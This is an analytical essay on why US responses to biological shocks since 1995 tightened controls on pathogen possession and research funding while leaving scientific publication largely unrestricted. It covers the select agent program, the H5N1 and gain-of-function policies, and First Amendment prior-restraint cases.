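# Why US responses to biological shocks controlled pathogens and research funding but not publication

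## What the US controlled after each biological shock, and what it left alone

Biosecurity policy is what a government does to keep dangerous germs, and the knowledge of how to make or use them, away from people who would use them to do harm. Most binding US rules are no more than thirty years old, and most followed a shock (an attack, an accident or an alarming research result) that suddenly put the danger on the political agenda. The rules take two main forms. A laboratory that wants to keep any of the dozens of germs and toxins on a federal list must register with the government, and the people who handle them must pass an FBI check. A scientist who wants federal money for certain risky experiments must accept the government's terms, and a July 2026 policy bars federal agencies from funding the riskiest experiments at all.

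After each biological shock since 1995, the US government tightened its control of pathogens or research funding but left its policy on publication largely unchanged. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Congressional Research Service, 2013) describes that policy, under which the results of fundamental research, the ordinary kind that scientists share openly, stay unrestricted unless the government classifies them. A scientist who finds a way to make a virus spread more easily can generally publish the method.

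The US government may well have left publication alone because the Constitution protects speech and scientists defended their freedom to publish. But a series of events in which the government did not restrict publication can't establish this without some idea of what it would have done if speech had been less protected or scientists had not objected.

### Material, activity and information

Dangerous research involves a material, an activity and some information, and a government can try to control any of them.

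The controlled material is usually a pathogen, an organism or virus that causes disease, such as *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague. Pathogens are physical things that must be stored and shipped, so inspectors can count vials and check locks, and prosecutors can charge people who hold vials without permission. Organizations and people must register to possess, use or transfer the pathogens and toxins known as select agents. In 2011, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, supervised 384 registered organizations and over 11,000 registered people.

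A government may care about what people do with a pathogen as well as whether they hold it, because the same vial can sit in a freezer for decades or be used in experiments that make its contents more dangerous. US agencies have mostly controlled experiments through funding conditions, which recipients of grants and contracts accept in return for the money. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) gives an example that later became notorious. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, it required the institute to stop work and report to NIH if any engineered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the parent virus. Such conditions bind only people who take the money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal government paid for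 about 53 percent of US basic research and 39 percent of applied research.

The information is what an experiment teaches, and the difficulty lies with dual-use results, findings with a legitimate purpose that someone could also use to cause harm. In 2001, researchers looking for a way to control animal pests accidentally discovered a change to the mousepox virus that made vaccination fail in mice. Because mousepox is closely related to smallpox, the discovery raised the fear that someone could do the same to smallpox. The government calls the most worrying work of this kind dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning legitimate research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

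Research findings cannot be locked away as pathogen samples can. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that scientists share preliminary results at seminars and conferences, so information may already have spread by the time officials decide to restrict it, and that a foreign journal may legally print what an American one may not. Restricting information is also legally difficult because an order that stops speech before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with more suspicion than punishment after the fact. *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* (Kraemer and Gostin, 2012) describes one such order. In 1979 the Department of Energy obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article about building a hydrogen bomb, but the injunction ended once the article came out elsewhere.

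The boundary between controlling research and controlling information is least clear in computing, because designing an organism on a computer is an activity that produces information. The July 2026 *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* leaves purely computational work outside its ban for now, even if the work uses software to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. The policy also commits the White House science office to convene a group that will monitor the overlap between biology and artificial intelligence.

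### Five shocks and the rules that followed

| Shock | What happened | Binding instrument that followed | Statute or funding rule | Binds publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 plague-culture order | A white supremacist bought plague bacteria by mail | Section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act (1996) | Statute | No |
| 2001 anthrax letters | Four letters killed five people | USA PATRIOT Act (2001) and Bioterrorism Act (2002) | Statute | No |
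| 2011 H5N1 influenza papers | Two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets | Federal policy on dual-use research of concern (2012) | Funding rule | Not directly; grant terms may touch it |
| 2014 federal laboratory accidents | Agencies mishandled anthrax, H5N1 and smallpox samples | Pause on new money for some virus experiments (2014) | Funding rule | No |
| COVID-19 | A pandemic began in Wuhan; its origin is in dispute | Ban on federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research (2026) | Funding rule | Not directly; grant terms may touch it |

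The first row shows how little the law initially restricted pathogens. Larry Wayne Harris, a food-laboratory employee in Ohio, bought $300 worth of plague bacteria by claiming that he owned a laboratory, according to the police account in the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. Staff at the Maryland repository that sold him the culture became suspicious and called the authorities, who found the vials in his car. Prosecutors then learned that no federal law restricted possession of the germ. *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, a Washington Post report in The Spokesman-Review, reports that they charged him with fraud for lying about who the customer was, and that he got 18 months' probation.

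Congress closed only part of that gap in 1996, when Section 511 told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. The rules were extended to possession and use only in response to the anthrax letters, which made 22 people ill. This sequence comes from *Bioterrorism*, a short history by the regulators at the Federal Select Agent Program. The duties that CDC lists for registered laboratories cover security, safety, background checks, training and incident reporting, but not publication.

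The H5N1 episode was the only one of these shocks set off by a manuscript. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal board that advises on dual-use research and cannot issue orders, asked two journals to leave out key details, then reversed its position a few months later. The journals published the papers, and the government tightened its review of the research it funds.

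The 2014 shock came from safety failures in the government's own facilities. Thomas Frieden, then CDC's director, told a House subcommittee that his staff had moved anthrax samples to lower-security laboratories without confirming that the bacteria were dead, and that CDC had at first recommended antibiotics for 81 employees. His testimony, *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* (Frieden, 2014), also describes a harmless flu culture that CDC contaminated with H5N1 and shipped to another laboratory. Around the same time, workers clearing a storage room on the NIH campus found vials labeled as smallpox that seemed to date from the 1950s (Infection Control Today, 2014). Nobody is known to have fallen ill from the CDC incidents, and none of the incidents involved an experiment to make a virus more dangerous. In October, the White House nevertheless stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza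 and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The government's answers to frequently asked questions gave the laboratory incidents as the reason (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause was binding for new funding and contract work, but scientists with existing grants were only asked to stop.

The cause of COVID-19 is disputed. Epstein, writing five years after the outbreak, found no definitive evidence for either a laboratory or a natural origin. The Trump administration holds that gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen to give it new or stronger properties, caused the pandemic through a leak in Wuhan. An AFP report in The Standard, *US curbs virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* (2026), links the July 2026 policy to that belief and to a May 2025 executive order. Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022 as part of a spending law, and the 2026 policy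 rests partly on a section of that law. But the prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research is an executive policy on funding. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work, including privately funded work, would require another statute.

Congress passed statutes after the two events in which someone obtained a pathogen and misused it or seemed likely to. When the worry was research by legitimate scientists, the government relied mainly on a funding rule. One plausible reason is that criminal law clearly fits mail-order plague and anthrax letters, while university virologists work on grants whose terms the government can revise. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) observed in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the scientific debate had also largely shifted over a decade, from biosecurity, the fear of misuse, to biosafety, the fear of accidents. Accidents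 come from the materials and activities in a lab, so censoring a paper does not prevent them.

Officials often had a proposal ready before a shock, so not every row shows a straightforward reaction. Epstein notes that the 2012 policy revived a 2007 NSABB recommendation. He also distinguishes the October 2014 pause, which responded to the accidents, from a policy on university oversight that the White House issued a month earlier and had been drafting since 2013.

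The last column also omits some limits on publication. Under the 2012 policy, an agency could agree with a researcher on how to communicate the results, write that into the grant, request voluntary redactions, or classify the work. The 2026 policy gives journals only advice (editors "could consider" stricter review). However, a funded project's risk plan may include a warning to publishers before researchers submit a manuscript, and research institutions that take federal money are to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. No shock produced a general federal rule on what scientists or journals may publish, and the restrictions that do exist come through federal funding or classification.

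### The claim, and what would count for or against it

The claim to test is that both law and political resistance kept the US government from controlling publication. The legal argument is that a rule against publishing unclassified science would conflict with First Amendment doctrine on prior restraint, so officials either did not propose one or could not have kept one in force. The political argument is that resistance from scientists, universities and journals limited the government to making requests.

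Both the legal and the political explanations have reasonable support. Kraemer and Gostin concluded that the government could have violated the First Amendment if it had forced the H5N1 researchers or the journals to withhold information, and that its request was lawful because it was not an order. The Congressional Research Service reported that some universities refuse any federal grant that requires them to show the funder a manuscript before publication, and that the editors of *Nature* decided after the H5N1 controversy not to consider redacted papers again.

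Only one of the five shocks, the H5N1 papers, directly raised the question of whether to control publication. Harris ordered a culture, the anthrax letters carried spores, the 2014 accidents happened in laboratories, and the dispute over COVID-19 is mainly about what one institute did with viruses and who paid for it. Even without the First Amendment, a lawmaker who wanted to prevent a repeat of any of these four would have had little reason to think about journals. The years after the anthrax letters may count as a partial second case, because journal editors volunteered in 2003 to screen manuscripts for weapons potential while the government was considering new requirements. The consistent pattern in the last column is therefore thin support for a general explanation.

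Better evidence would come from the decisions themselves. The legal half of the explanation is more convincing if officials wanted a binding rule on publication and gave it up on their lawyers' advice, or if the government restricts speech freely where the doctrine is weaker, as it does with people who hold security clearances. It is less convincing if the government had a lawful way to restrict publication, most obviously classification, and chose not to use it. Kraemer and Gostin thought the federal government has the power to keep sensitive life-science research from spreading but should use it sparingly. If they were right about the power, restraint in 2012 was at least partly a choice.

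The political explanation would be supported by a proposal that was under consideration until scientists objected and was then dropped. Objections alone are not enough, because scientists objected to other controls that were imposed anyway. In 2014 a group called Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both H5N1 teams, defended research on dangerous pathogens as safe and essential, yet the funding pause came within months. Other scientists had called for curbs on the same work, but scientists had also been divided over publishing the H5N1 papers. If resistance kept journals free of controls, there must be a reason it didn't protect grants. The reason might be legal, since a journal can refuse a request that has no legal force, but a laboratory can't refuse a funding cut.

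A third possibility is that officials considered restricting publication unworkable, whatever the courts or scientists thought. HHS explored a system that would give the withheld H5N1 details only to people with a legitimate need for them, but abandoned the idea as infeasible for those papers. The Congressional Research Service listed unresolved questions about who would hold the information, who would judge applicants, what would stop recipients from passing it on, and how the system would work across borders. If officials gave up for those reasons, they may never have had to decide whether the First Amendment allowed such restrictions.

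## How the select agent rules control possession of pathogens

In 1995, scientists who needed a particular microbe often ordered it from the American Type Culture Collection, a nonprofit in Maryland. It had tens of thousands of specimens in its catalog and took orders by phone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Germ Library's Inventory Is Making Detractors Queasy* (1998). Larry Wayne Harris, whose order for plague bacteria led to the select agent rules, inspected wells and tanks for a food-testing company and was certified only to test drinking water. The Los Angeles Times reported after his arrest that he had used the company's certification without permission and had told the supplier he was a microbiologist.

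The sale went through. Harris raised suspicion a few days later when he phoned to ask about his shipment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Citizen Scientists Attract Attention of Authorities*, federal agents reached his home the day after the bacteria arrived. The only safeguard that worked was one employee's judgment, and it did not prevent the delivery.

The three vials contained plague that had lost much of its potency. The Spokesman-Review reported that Harris insisted he was harmless and said he had been researching a book on biological warfare. Police first charged him with receiving stolen property, and the later federal fraud charge covered only his lie to the seller. If Harris had owned the laboratory he claimed to own, keeping plague in his glove compartment would probably not have been a federal crime.

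### From transfers to possession

Congress dealt with the Harris case in a section of a much larger law, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. According to CDC, the Act came in the wake of the Oklahoma City bombing, which happened a few weeks before Harris placed his order. The Act also included provisions about bombs, one of which ordered a study of bomb-making instructions.

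HHS asked CDC to write a regulation that would protect the public without hindering research, according to CDC's *The Select Agent Rule* (2002). CDC and other agencies drew up a list of 38 germs and toxins. From April 1997, a laboratory sending one of them to another laboratory had to register with CDC, report the transfer and check that the recipient had registered too. This would probably have stopped Harris, because his supplier would have had to check that his laboratory, which did not exist, was registered.

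But the 1996 system tracked shipments. A laboratory that already had anthrax in its freezer and never sent it anywhere did not need to register, so the government had no general record of who held what. The system also did not help prevent the misuse of a culture already in the building, because that required no shipment.

The anthrax letters exposed that gap, and Congress closed it in two steps. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 26, 2001, made it a crime to possess a select agent without a justified peaceful purpose. It also named categories of "restricted persons" who may not have access to select agents, such as people with serious criminal convictions. But the government still didn't know where the agents were until the Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 required everyone who held a listed agent to notify the government once, and then to register in order to keep it. The Act also set up a parallel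 program at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) for agents that threaten animals and crops.

Laboratories had little time to comply. HHS mailed forms across the country, and holders of agents on its list had to return them by September 10, 2002, less than three months after the Act became law. The first regulations took effect in February 2003, with further duties phased in until November 12. The FBI could not finish all its background checks by then. The Scientist's *US amends select agent regs* reports that the government decided to give provisional certificates to researchers who had submitted their paperwork on time. Without these certificates, many of them would have had to stop working because of the FBI's backlog.

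### How a laboratory gets and keeps permission

A laboratory's duties depend on which agents are on the select agent list. Congress directed HHS to consider how an agent affects human health, how contagious it is, whether drugs or vaccines work against it, and anything else the department thinks relevant. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002) explains that officials left out yellow fever virus because an effective vaccine exists. A 2005 Federal Register document of the same title explains that they declined to add the agents that cause Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease and kuru, two fatal brain diseases, because neither spreads easily enough to cause mass casualties. It also names the members of the interagency group that advised on the list, including the CIA and the Postal Service.

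Scientists objected to some of the choices, and HHS often overruled them. Researchers who work with macaque monkeys argued that herpes B virus should come off the list, because human infections were extremely rare and listing it would complicate shipping healthy monkeys that carry it. HHS kept the virus on the list in both 2002 and 2005, though it has since come off. In August 2026, the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's online text of the regulation, had 36 entries for threats to human health and another eight for agents that endanger both people and animals. USDA keeps its own list of agents that threaten only animals or plants.

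When HHS adds an agent to the select agent list, anyone who already holds it must notify CDC. In October 2012 HHS added the SARS, Lujo and Chapare viruses. According to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012), holders had until December 4 to notify CDC, and those who had never registered had until the following April to meet all the requirements.

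A laboratory's application to register covers the agents, the people who will have access to them, the work and the rooms. Inspectors visit before the government issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years. CDC's *FAQ for Select Agent Regulation (42 CFR 73)* says that the certificate is valid only for the agents, activities and locations it names, so a laboratory must get approval before it uses another room or changes its research objectives. The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and USDA run together, approved 960 such amendments in 2024, and 551 of them changed the description of the laboratory's work.

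Each organization also appoints a Responsible Official, who answers for its compliance. CDC recommends choosing someone who does not work with the agents, to avoid a conflict of interest.

Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories can't always know in advance that a patient's sample contains a select agent. The rules therefore exempt them from registration if they report what they find and, within seven days, destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory.

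The law makes the Attorney General responsible for checking individuals, and an FBI unit searches electronic records for anything that makes an applicant a restricted person. Under the 2005 rule, anyone able to gain possession of an agent has access to it, so a person with a key to the freezer needs approval even if he never opens it. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The FBI identified 18 restricted persons that year, seven because they were in the country illegally and six because of a criminal conviction. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. A person with a clean record and bad intentions will pass the check.

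A registered laboratory must also write plans for security, safety and emergencies, train its staff, and keep records that account for its agents. Stricter rules apply to Tier 1 agents, which the government considers most at risk of deliberate misuse with mass casualties or other devastating effects. The tier stems from a 2010 order in which President Obama told the agencies to rank the agents by risk and consider shortening the list. The resulting October 2012 rule did both, and added physical and information security standards for laboratories with Tier 1 agents. The tier includes the agents that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. In 2024, 119 organizations were registered for at least one Tier 1 agent.

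The sender must get separate approval from the program before shipping an agent, and the recipient must be registered. The program approved 231 transfers in 2024, but laboratories cancelled 47 of them before shipping.

Inspectors may come with or without notice, and they made 196 inspections in 2024. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release, and a release can be as minor as a spill outside a safety cabinet. That year laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. Eight of the losses were record-keeping errors, such as not updating the inventory after staff used up or destroyed samples, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth. None of the reported releases caused illness.

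Enforcement starts with a voluntary plan to fix the problems. The program can also suspend or revoke a registration, refer the organization for fines, or notify the FBI. Regulators rarely take these steps. In 2024 they suspended or revoked no registrations, referred one organization for possible fines, and sent 14 matters to the FBI, most of which involved the reported losses.

Prosecution is even rarer, but it can be severe. In the best-known case, agents arrested Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, in January 2003 after he reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing. The Scientist's *Plague researcher charged with new crimes* describes 15 initial felony counts of smuggling and lying to federal officials, and 54 more in September, including theft and fraud. A jury later acquitted him of most of the plague-related charges and convicted him mainly over his research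 contracts.

The select agent program has been shrinking. In 2024 it covered 230 organizations, about a third of them universities and most of the rest government laboratories or companies. CDC was the lead regulator for 193 of the 230, about half the number it supervised in 2011, and USDA led for the others. The government shortened the list of agents again in January 2025 by removing five, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) explains. Three of the five were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a disease people catch from livestock. Laboratories regulated by CDC had registered these three more often than any other agents, and some of those laboratories may now be able to leave the program. The same changes moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1.

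### Where the rules touch information

The select agent rules do reach toward information in a few places, and in each one they stop short of what scientists publish.

Besides whole organisms, the select agent list covers DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and genes that can produce a listed toxin in working form. The rules apply only to the physical molecules, so a scientist must register to possess such DNA but can keep its sequence in a text file or publish it in a journal without registering.

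HHS decided on technical grounds how small a piece of DNA to regulate. In 2002 it proposed to regulate any piece of smallpox virus DNA or RNA at least 100 nucleotides long. A commenter pointed out that smallpox virus shares many sequences with its relatives, including vaccinia, so the rule could have covered laboratories that did not work with smallpox. HHS dropped the proposal, without citing free speech in its explanation, and kept the rule that covers material capable of producing infectious virus.

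The regulations also define three types of restricted experiment. One gives a select agent resistance to a drug that doctors, veterinarians or farmers may need to control the disease. Another makes the genes for an exceptionally lethal toxin, which in practice means botulinum toxin. The third combines the virus that causes COVID-19 with parts of the one that causes SARS. A laboratory may not do these experiments or keep the products until the program approves the work and sets conditions.

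The select agent rules' provisions on experiments are a binding control on research itself, and unlike the grant terms that govern most risky experiments, they apply no matter who pays. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that when the rule came out, these provisions alarmed science advocates as much as the costs did. The program received only two requests in 2024, both for work on botulinum toxin, and approved both. It's unclear whether so few scientists ask because few want to do such work or because the approval process deters them. The regulation covers the experiment and its physical product, but not a paper about the experiment.

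The rules come closest to secrecy in protecting the government's own records. The program keeps a national database of registered laboratories, their locations, the agents they hold and the people with access. The 2002 Act protects certain registration information because such a list would be useful to a thief. Congress was therefore willing to withhold biosecurity information from the public when it concerned the location of pathogens. Scientists have little reason to publish these details, and protecting them did not restrict what journals could print.

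### Why possession is easier to regulate than knowledge

A vial of plague bacteria can't be in two laboratories at once, so an official can license one laboratory to have it and refuse another. Counting vials is an imperfect check because a few cells can grow into a full culture. But most of the losses that laboratories reported in 2024 were found because a freezer's contents didn't match the inventory.

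A possession rule also lets officials avoid judging ideas. Harris had written a book called *Bacteriological Warfare: A Major Threat to North America*. Congress could make it hard for someone like him to obtain plague bacteria without judging the book or his white supremacist politics. The background checks work in a similar way. Every refusal in 2024 was based on a person's immigration status, criminal record or pending charges, drug use or mental health history rather than their opinions.

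Storing anthrax is not plausibly a form of speech, so laboratories that object to the rules have to argue about cost or about whether an agent is dangerous enough to list. HHS received 110 written comments on the 2002 rule, and the ones it discussed in 2005 were mostly about which agents to list and how to define terms like "access". HHS changed some definitions in response but kept the system.

Scientists' resistance therefore did not prevent binding controls on pathogens, even where their objections had some merit, as with herpes B virus. It also did not prevent the later funding pause in 2014.

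### What the rules cost and what they miss

Brickley reported that the government expected the 2002 rule to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. The range is wide because a laboratory with one locked freezer has far less to secure than a large research center.

Registration can also be slow. One of the applications for new registration that the program approved in 2024 dated from 2019. Over the ten years to 2024, 105 organizations gave up their registrations. Those that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. That may be the full explanation, but an expensive registration also gives a laboratory a reason to decide it can do without a pathogen. I would not treat the falling number of registrations as a measure of lost research, because a laboratory that keeps an agent it doesn't use adds risk with little benefit.

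The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since 2003, no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public has fallen ill because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. This claim leaves out illness among workers, and nobody can know how many accidents or thefts there would have been without the rules. Most known exposures happen outside registered laboratories. Of the 945 people who received medical attention after releases in 2024, 876 were at unregistered laboratories, where staff may handle a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it.

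Government shutdowns disrupt enforcement. According to the Federal Select Agent Program (2026), a lapse in federal funding limited its work for 43 days in the fall of 2025 and delayed 19 of the 20 inspection reports that missed the 30-day target that year.

The rules also can't control samples that everyone has forgotten. The best-known example is the smallpox vials found at NIH in 2014. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary of a September 2026 federal notice, reports at least 100 discoveries of select agents in unregistered facilities since 2003. Some belonged to scientists who had left, and others carried obsolete names. CDC has proposed a dedicated form for reporting such discoveries and an explicit duty to report them immediately. It is taking comments until November 9, 2026.

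A more basic weakness is that the rules cover only the pathogens officials have listed. Before December 2012, laboratories did not have to tell CDC that they held the SARS virus, even though it had caused an outbreak in 2003. The virus that causes COVID-19 is still not on the list, although certain laboratory-made combinations of it with the SARS virus are. Officials have a good reason to leave out a virus that has already infected much of the world, since licensing its possession would burden thousands of laboratories and protect almost nobody. But a scientist who makes an unlisted virus more dangerous may have no duty to register. The rules also apply only to possession in the United States, so they did not apply to the Wuhan institute.

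Synthesis, the making of genetic material from sequence data, is the gap in the rules that matters most for publication. Congress wrote the 1996 and 2002 laws on the assumption that anyone who wanted a pathogen would have to get it from someone who had it, as Harris did. With synthesis, a person may be able to start from sequence data instead. The select agent rules apply once someone has made DNA or RNA that can produce a listed virus, but they place no duty on anyone who has only the sequence. The government could try to close the gap by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders, which would still be a control on material. To act any earlier, it would have to restrict the sequence itself, and so regulate what scientists may publish.

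## Why the First Amendment makes a ban on publication hard to enact

The First Amendment bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press." Courts allow exceptions, and a law against publishing a pathogen's sequence or a method for altering it would have to fit one of them.

A law that stopped speech in advance, rather than punishing it afterwards, would be a prior restraint, and a judge would presume it unconstitutional unless the government could meet a heavy burden of justification. The judge would also ask whether the law is based on content, meaning that an official has to read a paper to know whether the law covers it. A ban on describing how to alter a virus is based on content, while a limit on noise outside a hospital is not. It is less settled how far the same reasoning extends to computer code or to the numbers that make up an AI model.

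A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest, such as preventing mass deaths, and is narrowly tailored to that interest. The law fails if the government could protect that interest equally well while restricting less speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) gives the example of a New York law that seized the money criminals earned from books describing their crimes and gave it to victims. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it was not tailored narrowly enough to compensating victims.

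### Three cases on stopping publication in advance

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) set the main rule on publication bans in a dispute over a Minneapolis scandal sheet. A 1925 Minnesota law let officials ask a judge to close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In 1927 the county attorney used it against *The Saturday Press*, which had claimed that a Jewish gangster controlled the city's rackets, that the police chief was taking part in the graft, and that the county attorney himself was doing too little about it. To defend himself, the publisher had to prove both that the articles were true and that he had published them with good motives and for justifiable ends. A state judge permanently barred him from publishing any newspaper of that kind under any name, and he could be jailed for up to a year if he disobeyed.

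The Supreme Court reversed the order five to four, according to Oregon State University's *Press Freedoms*. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that a system in which a publisher had to satisfy a judge before he could print again was "of the essence of censorship." Officials who thought the paper had lied about them could sue for libel after publication.

Hughes added that the protection had limits. He wrote that nobody would question a wartime government's power to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops. He also listed obscenity and incitement to violence as exceptions. None of these exceptions applied to *The Saturday Press*, so they did not affect the result, but the remark about troopships became the starting point for the argument that the government may suppress information to protect national security.

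The Nixon administration made that argument in 1971 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decisions about Vietnam. According to *Biotechnology, Bioterrorism & the First Amendment*, a technology law review article in MTLR, this was the first time the federal government had sued on national security grounds to prevent the press from disclosing information. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court lifted the restraints on the *Times* and the *Washington Post* seventeen days after the *Times* began publishing the documents.

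The Court's brief joint opinion held only that the government had not met its burden, and the justices explained their reasons separately. FindLaw's *New York Times v. United States Case Study* reports that Justice Brennan would have allowed a restraint only in wartime, when publication would inevitably and immediately endanger troops or something equally vital. Justice Stewart asked whether publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Stewart's wording has mattered more because the government later won a case under it.

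That case was the 1979 dispute over *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article, the nearest precedent for a ban on technical information. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin recounts that the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy in February and asked it to check the technical details. The department answered that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued the next day.

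The Act made the government's case much easier than it had been in 1971. It restricts all data on the design of atomic weapons, whoever produces the data, until the government declassifies it. It also forbids anyone to disclose such data with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign country. The article's author, a freelance writer named Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources, but under this law that was no defense in itself.

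Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a court decides the case. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public and that it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly letting it publish could result in nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He concluded that the technical details were the modern equivalent of troop movements in wartime, and he saw no reason the public needed them to debate nuclear policy.

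In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the order, arguing that the secret was already public. Government documents containing it had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years after officials declassified them by mistake. Warren refused in a second opinion, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He held that the error had not put the documents in the public domain, and that the newspaper and magazine articles the defendants cited were too speculative to count. Kraemer and Gostin later described the information as already public when the court stopped publication, a claim Warren had considered and rejected twice.

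The order lasted a few more months. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that physicists at a national laboratory wrote to a senator, citing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. Another newspaper printed a letter by a private citizen who had worked out the secret. The government dropped the case, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

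No higher court decided whether Warren was right, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The order also kept the information secret for less than a year. Still, the case shows that a judge who believes the danger is catastrophic may find a way around the presumption.

In a brief in the case, the Federation of American Scientists, which counted half of America's Nobel laureates among its members, warned that recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. But the same technology, it added, could raise policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. The federation thought the parties should settle such conflicts out of court, and Warren offered the two sides a panel of mediators before he issued the injunction.

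### Requests, orders and classification

In *Science* in March 2012, Kraemer and Gostin applied this doctrine to the H5N1 papers, which the journals were still holding. They considered the request lawful because the journals could refuse it without penalty. In their view, a threat to cut off funding would have been compulsion, just as a legal order would, and even an informal threat to prosecute a publisher can be unconstitutional.

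A government request can be hard to tell from an order when the government also funds the research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dual Use Research* points out that scientists who refuse NSABB's advice could lose funding because the government funds so much of their work. A journal that takes no federal money can refuse more easily than the scientists whose paper it wants to publish. Whether the government may write limits on publication into a grant is a separate legal question.

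Classification is the clearest exception. The government may stop people from revealing properly classified research they obtained under a security clearance, even after they leave government work. But a publisher who lawfully obtains the same information has a right to print it, as the newspapers did in 1971. This exception also does not cover a university virologist who makes a discovery without a clearance.

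President Obama's 2009 order on classification gives agencies considerable room to classify research. It bars them from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to the national interest, but it lets them classify scientific matters related to national security if they can describe the damage that disclosure would do. Classification also lets agencies withhold records that the public requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Without that protection, a journal's redactions might achieve little if an agency held the full data. A 2010 order did not automatically exempt sensitive but unclassified records from the act, so an agency that wanted to be sure of withholding biological findings would have to classify them.

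The law is much less certain for results that the government calls sensitive but does not classify. Kraemer and Gostin found that no court had directly ruled on whether the government could suppress such results, even when it had paid for the work. They expected courts to be more hostile to broader restrictions. They thought the key questions were whether the information posed a genuine security risk and whether the restraint was the least restrictive way to address it.

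If the government can suppress classified results but not sensitive ones, an official can get around the limit by classifying a paper. Researchers can challenge that decision, but they rarely win easily. Because courts usually leave classification decisions alone, officials had a way to restrict biology papers, which weakens the claim that the First Amendment alone stopped them. Classifying the papers, however, would have prevented scientists without clearances from working with the results.

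Officials once interfered with scientific journals more directly. In 2003 the Treasury Department told a large engineering society that its journals could send papers from countries under US sanctions out for review but needed a license to edit them, because it considered editing a service to foreign authors. The department reversed itself in 2004. Kraemer and Gostin thought a First Amendment challenge would probably have succeeded, but they did not show that legal doubts caused the reversal.

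### What Congress did about bomb-making instructions

Congress also tried to restrict dangerous information in the bill that became the 1996 law regulating shipments of pathogens. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. That June the Senate unanimously approved an amendment by Senator Dianne Feinstein that would have made it a crime to distribute information on making explosives if the person intended it to be used for a crime or knew that it likely would be. House and Senate negotiators removed the amendment from the final bill and ordered a study instead. Senator Joe Biden tried to send the bill back to restore the amendment, but lost 51 to 48.

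A study by the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) found that anyone could easily get bomb-making instructions. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications devoted largely to the subject, and one website offered more than 110 texts. Investigators also had strong circumstantial evidence that criminals used such material, but the department concluded that a general ban on publishing it would almost certainly fail.

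The department's lawyers distinguished three kinds of speech. The government may punish someone for merely advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is intended to produce lawless action right away and is likely to do so. A manual that sits on a shelf for years rarely meets that standard. To punish someone for publishing true information obtained lawfully, the government needs an interest "of the highest order" and a narrowly tailored law. The department was willing to assume that keeping explosives away from violent criminals was such an interest. But Congress would not ban encyclopedias, engineering manuals and conversations between professionals, so the same information would stay available and a ban on other sources would accomplish little.

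The department's third category was speech that forms part of a crime, such as explaining to a partner how to carry out a robbery the two are planning. The First Amendment gives little protection to that kind of speech. The department therefore advised Congress to punish people who distribute instructions intending that someone use them for a crime, or knowing that a particular recipient plans to do so.

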